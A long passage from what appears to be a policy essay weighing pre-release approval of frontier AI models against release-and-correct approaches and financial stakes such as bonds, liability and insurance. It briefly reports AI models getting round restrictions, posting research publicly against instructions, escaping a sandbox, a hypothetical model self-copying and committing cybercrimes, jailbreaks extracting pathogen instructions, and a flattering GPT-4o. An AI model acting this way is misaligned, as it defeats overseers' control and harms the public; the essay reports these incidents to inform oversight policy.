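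If recall averts 30% of the loss from a dangerous model, the test adds 2.6 before counting the wait and 1.6 after, so it is still worth doing. If recall averts 80%, the test adds only 0.1 before counting the wait, and the wait outweighs that benefit. A developer would lose less time by running the government's tests at the same time as its own.

Delays in approval can harm a country as well as a company. *Certified Safe* observes that no developer's lead lasts more than a year, so a slow American agency might let foreign rivals catch up. It also points out that a stolen model would give away the same lead at once, and that the security checks in an approval scheme make theft less likely. Which effect is larger depends on how slow the agency is and how skilled the thieves are, and both are hard to judge.

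### The gates that already exist

In the US, an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework for testing frontier models before release, and the White House completed it in August. According to Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, the tests assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the government invites developers to take part but can't compel them.

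The arrangement may be less voluntary in practice than it sounds. By October Conner was calling it a de facto licensing system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. They also reported that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

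The White House framework is hard to judge because its rules are secret. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing the hacking tests would help developers train their models to pass and might help attackers too. Aircraft certification keeps manufacturers' designs confidential, but anyone can read the requirements the aircraft must meet. Under the White House framework, outsiders can't tell what a model had to do to pass or whether officials treated two developers alike.

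The framework also reportedly covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish. By the previous section's argument, this is backwards, because advance approval is most valuable when a release is hardest to undo, as it is with published weights. The best defence of the limit is probably that officials can easily reach the few American companies that make the most capable closed models, while a developer abroad could publish its weights even if the US government objected.

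The European Union's AI Act requires a company to complete a conformity assessment before it sells an AI system for a high-risk use, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The system must meet the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and the company must sign a declaration that it does. In most cases the company does the assessment itself, but an outside body must take part for some biometric systems and for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need outside certification.

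These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards that companies need for the assessment weren't ready, and *Certified Safe* expects a similar problem with its list of requirements.

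The EU requires a conformity assessment before the sale of a CV-sorting program, but this requirement doesn't apply to a frontier model as such. The developer of one of the most capable general-purpose models has to evaluate it, reduce serious risks and notify the European Commission, but doesn't need anyone's approval before release.

### Who wants what in Washington

Several American politicians want the law to require frontier models to pass a check before release, but they differ a good deal on how much power the government should have at that stage.

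| Proposal | What it would do before release | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Warner's bill | Give a federal board access to a model 45 days ahead | Blocked on 29 September |
| Draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Let the government block an unsafe model, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |
| Senator Josh Hawley's proposal | Make testing mandatory | No timetable for a vote in mid-September |
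| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Require approval for each advanced model | Introduced by early December |
| SAFE AI Act, from three House members | Set up government evaluations and a power to block | Discussion draft in early December |
| Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act | Set up government evaluations and a power to block, with less prescriptive rules | Revised version by early December |

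Hawley has wanted something like this since at least 2023, when he and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed licences that would depend on testing before deployment, risk management and incident reporting. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill. That month, Stanciuc (2026) found no date for a vote on Hawley's safety bill or on two other AI bills, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

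The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft seemed to have better prospects, because Thune leads the Senate's Republican majority and Cruz chairs the committee responsible. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a "duty of care", under which developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The senators hadn't published a text and were still arguing about who would run the tests and how much power the government would have.

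Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the committee couldn't take up a bill until after the November election. Trump may be a further obstacle. Thune said guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me", but Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*) reported that Trump saw no role for Congress in setting them.

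The bills that appeared by December go further. Hashim and colleagues call MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act the strongest and most comprehensive so far. Those two and the FRONTIER Act would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The senators' draft would have overridden stricter state laws, but none of these three bills would.

Some developers also favour a government check before release. Anthropic has said that it supports giving the government a statutory power to block a release. This is weaker than requiring approval, because a developer can release a model unless officials act in time to block it, whereas under an approval requirement a slow or understaffed agency keeps the model off the market.

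The 1938 drug law worked more like the second arrangement. The FDA had 60 days to refuse a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and let the FDA require clinical trials showing that a drug was safe and effective.

Much of the case for approval depends on making the developer produce the evidence. A power to block does this badly on its own, because officials have to build a case against the model, and perhaps defend it in court, using information that the developer mostly holds. MONITOR fits the argument better, but it would mean longer delays whenever the agency is slow. The senators could have partly fixed this weakness in their power to block by adding compulsory testing. Klobuchar asked for roughly that in September, when she said any deal must make developers work with government experts to test and verify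 their models.

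## The case for releasing, watching and correcting

Some of the most useful evidence about a model exists only once people are using it, so a developer can't produce that evidence for approval before release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives this as its reason for "iterative deployment". It releases a series of gradually more capable models, watches what people do with each one, and uses the lessons to make the next one safer.

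OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, so it treated early models with great caution and initially held back GPT-2. The company now expects AI to improve steadily, in which case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

### What use reveals

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020. About two years later, OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most" and that the company had learned far more from deployment than it could have from research alone.

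The best recent example is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round it. OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour. The company noticed it because it had given the model to only a few staff and was monitoring its use.

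OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught much more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged all the misses to be minor. It then restored limited access.

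This is good evidence that tests miss things. It is weaker evidence for releasing models to the public early, since OpenAI learned all of it from its own staff. One of the incidents also shows how quickly a mistake can spread. The model posted research on a public website after its users had told it to share the results only inside the company. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already seen the method, a harmless way to train small models faster, and used it in their own work.

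The public does provide some information that staff can't. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) points out that the health questions people ask often differ greatly from the ones in test sets. People also change how they ask as they get used to a model. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, want developers to test before release and monitor afterwards, and they doubt that waiting for complaints is enough.

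### Time to adapt

OpenAI also argues that early release gives society time to adjust. For example, a bank that encounters crude voice clones this year can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity before convincing ones arrive. If developers kept the technology in the laboratory for five years, the first clones the bank encountered might already be convincing.

Releasing, watching and correcting works only if models improve gradually enough for the early dangers to be mild. GPT-2 was harmless, but in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz thinks it would be very dangerous to conclude that holding it back was stupid without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake. The next model that a developer worries about may actually be dangerous.

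By 2026 the steps were large enough to worry OpenAI. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

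In November, Altman and Greg Brockman, who leads the company with him, used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

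OpenAI, the best-known advocate of iterative deployment, now wants something like a gate for the most capable systems. This is only a partial reversal, because OpenAI had already accepted that some models might be too risky for general release. It suggested giving those models only to trusted users, or releasing technologies the AI had developed but not the AI itself. The argument for learning from use is therefore strongest for models whose worst failures society can tolerate, and someone has to test a model to find out whether it meets that condition.

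### Harm depends on context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, object to gates for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people should think of AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that takes a long time to spread through an economy, not as an impending superintelligence.

They argue that "whether a capability is harmful depends on context", and that a model often lacks this context. Suppose a criminal wants to trick an office worker into giving up a password. He asks a model to summarise her public profile and then to write her a friendly, persuasive email. A marketing department might make the same requests. Only the criminal's plan makes them harmful, and he doesn't reveal it to the model. A developer that blocks such requests to avoid helping the criminal will also annoy the marketers.

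Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences at the point where an attack arrives. Email filters can catch malicious messages, browsers can warn about fake websites, and employers can train their staff. For biological weapons, they would check orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. They call the general approach resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm, whatever causes it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts resilience with "the false comfort of prediction". The approach includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better tools for defenders.

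The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (May 2026) reply that governments have overreacted to new technology before. For example, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

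Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed humans for years. Anyone could download these programs, which became standard tools for defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on AI to gain a few months at most, because rivals and freely downloadable models catch up quickly.

The password example is convincing for passwords but less so for a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, because a small hospital can't repair all its systems in a week. Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They expect hospitals, schools and power grids to be at real risk, and agree that restricting access might help in the short run. They also regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild step that could give defenders time to prepare, and a few months could help a hospital a lot if it used them well.

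A harder problem is that resilience needs a competent government. Agencies have to cooperate, and Congress has to pay for defences in thousands of places. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American record on this underwhelming, and think one attraction of restricting AI companies is that the president can do it alone. Giving up testing before release is therefore risky, because the defences meant to replace it may never be built.

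### Who would control a gate

Opponents of licensing also worry about who would hold power. According to TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*, Altman wrote in April 2026 that either "a small handful of companies" could control superintelligence or people could hold decentralised power. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that a future with widely distributed power would be safer.

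Narayanan and Kapoor, who have less of a stake in the matter than a large AI company, argue that if a licensing system leaves only a few companies, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and one flaw will affect all of them. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s partly because so many computers ran it. Fewer outside researchers would also be able to study the best models closely. Narayanan and Kapoor want supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, since each new technology with dangerous uses could justify another extension of government power.

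The White House has also opposed licensing, at least in name. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2*, Sriram Krishnan, an outgoing adviser, said Donald Trump would never support a formal licensing regime for AI. But the administration's testing framework, with its unpublished rules, may concentrate power more than a formal licence would.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose gates, also favour spreading powerful models widely, including by letting people download them, because they don't trust a few companies to control the technology. But correction after release works best on hosted models, so this policy can make a bad release harder to stop.

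### The tools for correcting a release

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues listed five kinds of measures as part of an early plan for correcting hosted models. The plan borrows from the way companies respond to computer break-ins. A developer can combine the measures, and each needs some preparation.

| Measure | Examples | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Ban certain people, or admit only an approved list | A way to identify users, including those who reach the model through another company's product |
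| Limits on volume | Cap requests per hour, or the number of users or applications | Caps it can change quickly, and exemptions for customers such as emergency services |
| Limits on abilities | Filter outputs, shorten the model's working memory, stop users from retraining it | Filters that work, and tests of whether an ability has really gone |
| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from the web and other tools | A written policy and knowledge of what customers are doing |
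| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut the power, destroy the model | Substitutes for customers who depend on it, and contracts that allow the interruption |

A staged rollout can also use a list of approved customers. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

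O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to decide in advance what will trigger each measure and who can order it. Some measures have to be automatic. A filter must immediately block instructions for making a new pathogen, because the damage may be done once the user has read them. Other decisions need human judgement, and several people could share the power to make them. On Toyota's production line, for example, any worker could pull a cord to stop work.

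They then imagine how a full shutdown might go. A company has offered a very capable model for six months, and its filters have prevented misuse. Then the weights of another developer's model leak. People use the leaked model to invent jailbreaks faster than the company can block them, and the company's model soon starts giving out dangerous information, including a way to develop airborne rabies.

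The company's monitoring system detects a jump in attacks around the time people start boasting about them on Twitter, and it automatically removes the users it has caught. The security team alerts the head of information security and calls an emergency meeting. The managers consider keeping the model available to a short list of trusted customers. They decide to shut off everyone because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts.

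Customers in safety-critical work get help first, and switch to weaker systems or human staff. The company informs the government and other developers, who discuss whether to withdraw their models too. It then gets a copy of the leaked model, uses it to train better defences, tests the result and restores service, perhaps after outside experts check the work.

In this story, the monitoring works, the managers agree quickly, and the customers have something else to use, but nobody can take back the instructions the model has already given out.

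Developers have since made the shutdown itself fast. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order during research. But a research model has no paying customers, and deciding to shut down a public model may be harder than carrying out the decision. O'Brien and colleagues worry that cautious companies will lose customers to less cautious ones, and suggest that regulators or industry standards may have to push companies to act.

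### How car recalls work

The US already has a large system for releasing products first and correcting them later. Under a law that Congress passed in 1966, car makers don't need the government's approval before they sell a new model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for things such as brakes and airbags, and the process then goes roughly as follows:

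1. The maker certifies that its own cars meet the standards. NHTSA buys some cars and tests them.
2. After sales begin, the maker regularly sends NHTSA information about deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. Drivers can also complain to NHTSA directly.
3. A maker that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it. NHTSA can also investigate for itself and order a recall, which the maker can challenge in court.
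4. The maker writes to the owners, normally within 60 days, and must repair or replace the car or refund the owner.
5. The maker reports each quarter how many cars it has repaired.

The weakness of car recalls is that owners have to take their cars to a garage, and many don't. The US Government Accountability Office put the average share of cars repaired at about 65% for recalls between 2000 and 2008. Older cars are a particular problem because they have often changed hands, and the maker may not have the current owner's address.

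A software update can fix a car without a trip to the garage. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, controls its whole fleet and can update every car. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars because their software could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. It knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024, and Waymo released new software that November, before the formal recall. NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, so the fix seems to have worked.

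Another recall went less well. In September 2025 a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. NHTSA began investigating in October, and by 17 November Waymo had updated its cars. It formally recalled 3,067 of them in December. But the school district in Austin, whose buses carry cameras, reported further violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. Waymo had reached every car within about two months, far faster than an ordinary recall could, but the repair didn't fully work, so a completion rate of 100% can overstate a recall's success.

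### Whether models are enough like cars

A hosted AI model is even easier to update than a taxi fleet, though the comparison is less encouraging in other respects. When OpenAI rolled back an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, users didn't have to do anything.

People usually notice when a car fails. There is a wreck, a driver or witness who can describe what happened, and a number on the car that identifies its maker. In Austin there was also video. An AI-assisted fraud leaves much less evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor write that tracing harm to a product is fairly easy in transport but extremely hard with social media, where researchers still disagree about the effects. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

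The damage from a faulty car is also fairly limited. One crash kills a few people, and after several similar crashes the maker and NHTSA can work out what is wrong. An AI model that helps someone start an epidemic could do more harm in its first disaster than a defective car does in all its crashes. Removing a defective brake also takes away nothing useful, whereas removing a model's ability to find software flaws takes it away from defenders as well as attackers.

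Car makers also certify their vehicles against detailed federal standards, and the law lets NHTSA enforce those standards and order recalls. Frontier models have no comparable standards. Without them, a developer's certification would mean much less, and writing them would run into the same difficulty as the list of requirements in *Certified Safe*. The European Union requires approval for new types of car before sale, so the American system isn't the only way to regulate cars.

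Supporters of release and correction can reply that the car safety system also took time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of motoring people didn't consider safety the manufacturers' responsibility, and that standards and expectations have had over a century to develop. Governments could start building an equivalent for AI now by requiring developers to disclose more and report harmful incidents, and by protecting whistleblowers. Congress could also let a regulator order recalls without making anyone apply for a licence.

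This is a good answer on legal power, which Congress could supply with a single act. It only partly answers the problem of visibility, since better reporting would reveal some harms that people now miss but wouldn't identify the model behind every fraud. It doesn't solve the problem of scale. The 1966 law came about six decades after the first mass-produced cars, and many thousands of Americans died on the roads each year in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept some learning from accidents because they regard an AI catastrophe caused by a model's own aims as speculative, and expect defences elsewhere to limit deliberate misuse. Someone who thinks either kind of catastrophe is likely in the next few years has much less reason to accept learning this way.

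## The case for making developers put money at stake

Officials have to judge how dangerous a model is before approving it, or notice the harm it causes before recalling it. Supporters of putting developers' money at stake would leave more of this work to the developer, which usually knows its model best. A developer whose model caused serious harm would forfeit a bond, pay damages or face higher insurance premiums.

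### How much the developer has to lose

Suppose a developer gains 10 from releasing a model but loses a stake of S if the model causes a disaster. Only the developer knows q, the chance of a disaster. It expects to lose q × S, so it releases the model only if q is below 10/S. Raising the stake from 20 to 100 lowers this threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. Officials don't need to know q for this to work, which is a big part of the idea's appeal.

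Now suppose that a disaster would cost society 1,000 and that society, like the developer, gains 10 from a release. Society would want to stop any model with a chance of disaster above 0.01. A developer that owns only 100 can't lose more than that, so it will accept a chance of up to 0.1, ten times as high. Shavell described the same problem in judgment-proof firms, which can't pay for all the harm they might cause.

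Compulsory insurance could fix this without making the developer any richer. If the developer has to insure against the full loss of 1,000, and the insurer charges the expected loss, a model with a 0.05 chance of disaster costs 50 to insure. The developer won't pay 50 to gain 10. A model with a 0.005 chance costs only 5 to insure, so the developer releases it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes this as drawing the expected losses forward. The developer pays for the risk while it still has the money, instead of after a disaster it couldn't afford.

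However, the insurer must be able to tell the two models apart. If they are equally common and look the same from the outside, it will charge 27.5 for each, and the safer model won't be released either.

Even a large stake won't stop a developer from releasing a model it wrongly believes is safe, and a stake deters less if victims may never trace a disaster to the developer.

### How a performance bond works

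Builders were using bonds long before anyone worried about AI. The buyer of a building requires the contractor to pay for a performance bond, issued by a company called a surety, which is often a subsidiary of an insurance company. The surety guarantees that the contractor will do the work. If the contractor breaks the contract, the buyer makes a claim. The surety can then pay for the contractor to finish, find another contractor, or, as a last resort, pay out the value of the bond.

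On US federal construction projects, the bond usually covers the whole contract price. Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2018), in *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?*, put the usual premium at 0.5% to 3% of that price. Before agreeing to a bond, the surety examines the contractor's finances, experience, management and other commitments. It charges risky contractors a higher premium, which they add to their bids, making them less likely to win.

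The surety also has a reason to keep watching the contractor after the buyer signs the contract, since it must pay if the work goes wrong. It has a legal right to information about progress and payments, and the buyer and contractor need its consent to change the terms.

European buyers more often ask for a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a fixed sum on demand. The bank makes the contractor pledge assets to cover the whole sum, so it takes almost no risk and has little reason to find out whether the contractor is any good. Similarly, requiring an AI developer to lock up its own cash would give it a reason to be careful without giving anyone else a new reason to check its work.

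### What happened when builders stopped needing bonds

The US government has required bonds on its construction projects since 1894, but for most of that time the rules changed too little for anyone to measure what the bonds achieved. In October 2010, the government raised the contract value above which it required a bond from $100,000 to $150,000, so a contractor bidding for a $120,000 job no longer needed one.

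Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022), in *Supplier selection and contract enforcement*, used this change to study federal contracts from 2005 to 2015. They found that bonds improved contractors' performance by 10.5% on delays and 3.7% on extra costs. After subtracting the premiums, they estimated that bonds saved about 4% of the budget for federal construction projects, and 16% for mid-size ones.

The new threshold also freed the same contracts from a lot of official paperwork, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix up the two effects. In the 2018 version of the study, Giuffrida and Rovigatti separated them by looking at contracts for other services the government buys, such as maintenance and IT, which escaped the paperwork too but had never needed bonds. Contracts above $150,000, to which all the old rules still applied, gave an idea of what would have happened without the change.

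That version also reports that contracts went better without the paperwork, by 7.2% on time and 5.3% on cost, which is awkward for supporters of official checks. The benefit came from the less competent half of government offices, with no significant effect in the other half. These were small contracts, and time-wasting paperwork for builders is very different from a test for hacking ability. Still, an AI agency that can't hire good reviewers should worry about this result.

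Bonds may have helped because sureties monitored contractors, kept weak firms out (selection), or both. If sureties only monitored, removing the bonds should have made the same firms do worse work, whereas selection would mean that different firms also started winning. In the 2018 version, 15% of the firms that began winning contracts in the $100,000 to $150,000 range after the change had previously won only smaller ones, compared with 5% around an artificial cut-off in 2008, when nothing had changed, and about 10% around another in 2012. That points towards selection, but many firms enter and leave this market anyway, and the 2022 article calls its evidence on both selection and monitoring "suggestive".

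### Texas makes its drillers post bonds

Builders mostly finish their work even without a bond, since fewer than 1% of federal construction contractors default. Texas oil and gas producers are a harder test of bonds. Somebody has to plug a well when it runs dry, but a small producer could profit from the well for years, go bankrupt before it runs dry, and leave others to pay for the cleanup.

In 2001, Texas passed a law that made oil and gas producers insure against damage they couldn't pay for themselves. Insurers based premiums on each producer's finances and safety record. Boomhower (2019) studied the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

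The requirement took effect in March 2002, and each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare similar firms that needed a bond at different times of the same year.

Boomhower's online appendix gives many of the figures:

- The share of firms leaving the industry rose by about five percentage points, to around 16%.
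- Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left in the first year of the rule, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share stayed at 7%.
- Production by all but the largest fifth of firms fell by about 5%.
- Firms that went out of business had been leaving behind about 16 abandoned wells a month. After the rule applied to them, they left about 3.
- The rate at which producers broke the state's rules fell by about 23%.

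The last two figures compare one period with another, so something else could have caused part of the improvement. But the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water protection rules fell among small producers and hardly changed among large ones. One would expect this difference if the bonds were responsible, because large producers already had plenty to lose.

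Some of the improvement came from the worst firms leaving the business. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of their production. The production they didn't take over was expensive, and Boomhower thinks it may have cost society more than it was worth. Firms that can make a profit only by leaving others to clean up after them probably should close.

This is the best evidence that putting money at stake can prevent harm as well as pay for it. But it worked on small firms (a fifth of Texas producers had revenues below about $27,000 a year), and in AI the companies with the most dangerous models are mostly among the largest. A bond that drove out a few start-ups but didn't affect the leading developers would achieve very little.

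### Firms that gamble, and bonds that are too small

Bonds matter most for firms close to bankruptcy. *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts* (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2003) explains why a buyer who takes the lowest bid may get the contractor most likely to fail.

Suppose a building is equally likely to cost 80 or 120. A healthy firm will have to pay the cost either way, so it bids the average, 100. A firm with no assets can bid as little as 80. If the cost is low it breaks even, and if the cost is high it declares bankruptcy and leaves the buyer with a half-finished building.

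More competition makes this worse. If one firm in ten is in this condition, the chance that at least one bidder is rises from 27% with three bidders to 65% with ten. But firms also differ in efficiency, which this theory ignores, so a buyer may still do better with more bidders.

A surety charges a shaky firm more for its bond, which raises the firm's bid. In this example, a bond of 40 would remove the shaky firm's advantage, and a smaller one would only reduce it. The American practice of covering the full price, about 100 here, makes the buyer pay for more protection than he needs. Calveras and colleagues show that the best bond size depends on how bad the surprises could be, how many firms are bidding and what a bankruptcy would cost the buyer, but not on the building's expected cost.

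If a government required AI bonds, setting them as a percentage of training costs would be a mistake, even though those costs are fairly easy to measure. A model that is good at designing pathogens needs a larger bond than one that isn't, even if it cost less to train.

Some AI companies may also be tempted to gamble on a risky release. A developer that is running out of money and falling behind its rivals could save itself with one impressive release, and it has little to lose if the release goes badly, because it was about to fail anyway. If several developers are in this position, the public has to worry most about the most desperate one.

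Even when a government knows roughly what the damage will cost, it may still require too small a bond. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), an American campaign group, explains that when a company on federal land goes bankrupt, taxpayers pay for any clean-up that its bond doesn't cover. The federal land agency puts the average cost of plugging a well and restoring the surface at $71,000. *Fueling Failure*, a study by the campaign group Public Citizen, looked at large oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020. The companies had bought $281 million in bonds but estimated that they owed $1.6 billion for environmental damage.

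If officials can misjudge the size of the bond for a mine or well, they will find it much harder to set the right amount for a frontier model. The companies that have to post the bonds will also lobby for small ones.

### When security replaces checking

A large bond could make a regulator careless. Collateral, the property a borrower loses if he doesn't repay a loan, may do the same to banks. Manove, Padilla and Pagano (2001), in *Collateral versus Project Screening*, call banks lazy if they rely on collateral when they should examine the borrower's plans. Suppose a man wants a loan to open a restaurant on a street where three have already closed. A bank with a claim on his house can lend to him without asking about the street, because it gets its money back either way. But he may lose his house over a project that an experienced lender would have talked him out of.

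An earlier version, Manove, Padilla and Pagano's *Collateral vs. Project Screening* (1998), concludes more bluntly that high collateral can lead competing banks to screen too little. Both versions suggest that limiting the collateral banks can demand might make the credit market work better.

Collateral could plausibly make banks lazy about screening borrowers, but some Italian evidence is against this. *Some New Evidence on the Role of Collateral* (Argentiero, 2009) found that collateral and screening rose together. Its measure of screening, the number of bank employees per unit of credit, is crude because employees do many other things. The paper also found that riskier borrowers seemed to post more collateral, whereas the theory predicts that safer ones will.

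An AI regulator holding a developer's bond has less reason to skip testing than a bank holding a house as collateral has to skip checking the borrower. The house covers the bank's loss, but a bond of a few billion dollars would cover only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. Officials and politicians might still treat the bond as a reason to cut back on testing, especially if developers argued that they shouldn't have to pay for both.

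### Making AI developers liable

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, applies these ideas to AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argues that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers put the general public at risk. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place.

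American law already allows people to sue an AI developer, but Weil considers it too weak. In his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he objects that victims have to prove negligence (that the developer was less careful than it should have been) and that courts can award only limited punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's own loss).

Proving negligence is hard when nobody has settled what a careful AI developer does. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many leading developers may still be open to negligence claims. When a company publicly accepts that its models could cause a catastrophe and commits to safety standards, it helps victims argue that reasonable care includes those standards. This gives the commitments some legal force, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to advise against making them.

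Weil would prefer strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Writing in Noema, he compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Someone whose tiger mauls a neighbour has to pay even if the cage was good, so the neighbour doesn't have to prove that the cage was inadequate.

Some harms would still be too large for anyone to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed the coverage of any plausible insurance policy. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters on this scale.

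He therefore wants courts to use punitive damages to make developers pay earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that the developer can pay for, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm from the disaster is $10 million, but the developer will never pay for it if the disaster would destroy the company. A court could instead add $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident. At a 1 in 100 chance, that would raise the developer's expected payment by $10 million, which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

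This idea is clever, but courts would find it hard to apply. A judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts may disagree about that chance by a factor of a thousand. Some models might also cause a catastrophe without causing a smaller accident first, in which case nobody would have paid anything in advance. The idea would work best for near misses, such as a model that escapes its developer's control and does modest damage before someone stops it.

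Weil (2024), in *The Limits of Liability*, also accepts that liability wouldn't do much to restrain a government, because the law shields many governments from lawsuits and officials care more about politics than about damages that taxpayers would pay. If a government took over the leading AI companies, liability would lose much of its force just as the models became most powerful.

### Compulsory insurance

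By 2026, Weil had made insurance part of his framework. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would propose insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Punitive damages would address risks that nobody can insure. Tying the requirements to capabilities would spare a small company with a harmless model and avoid the mistake of tying them to cost.

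Insurance has an obvious drawback, which is that a developer with good cover has less to lose from a disaster. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can counter it in several ways:

- leave the developer to pay part of every loss;
- charge more for riskier behaviour;
- inspect the developer's work, and refuse cover if it ignores agreed precautions;
- pay for safety research that benefits all its customers.

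Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Insurers have done well in some industries. For example, American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. In other industries, insurers have charged too little to win customers, or have encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information.

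Trout expects insurance to add least where customers can protect themselves. If a chatbot often gives bad advice, people will stop paying for it, with or without an insurer. He thinks insurance could do more about rare, large accidents that harm outsiders, who can't take their business elsewhere. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to other companies' servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

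Standard insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks like this. Insurers have become wary of smaller AI risks too. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses, drafted by the data company Verisk, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Some insurers do cover AI risks. Munich Re, for example, has for years insured companies against AI systems that perform worse than promised, but this is very different from covering harm that a frontier model causes to the public.

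Trout doesn't expect the market to fill this gap by itself. He wants governments to make a few major developers buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it owns alone, because no outsider would then have money at risk.

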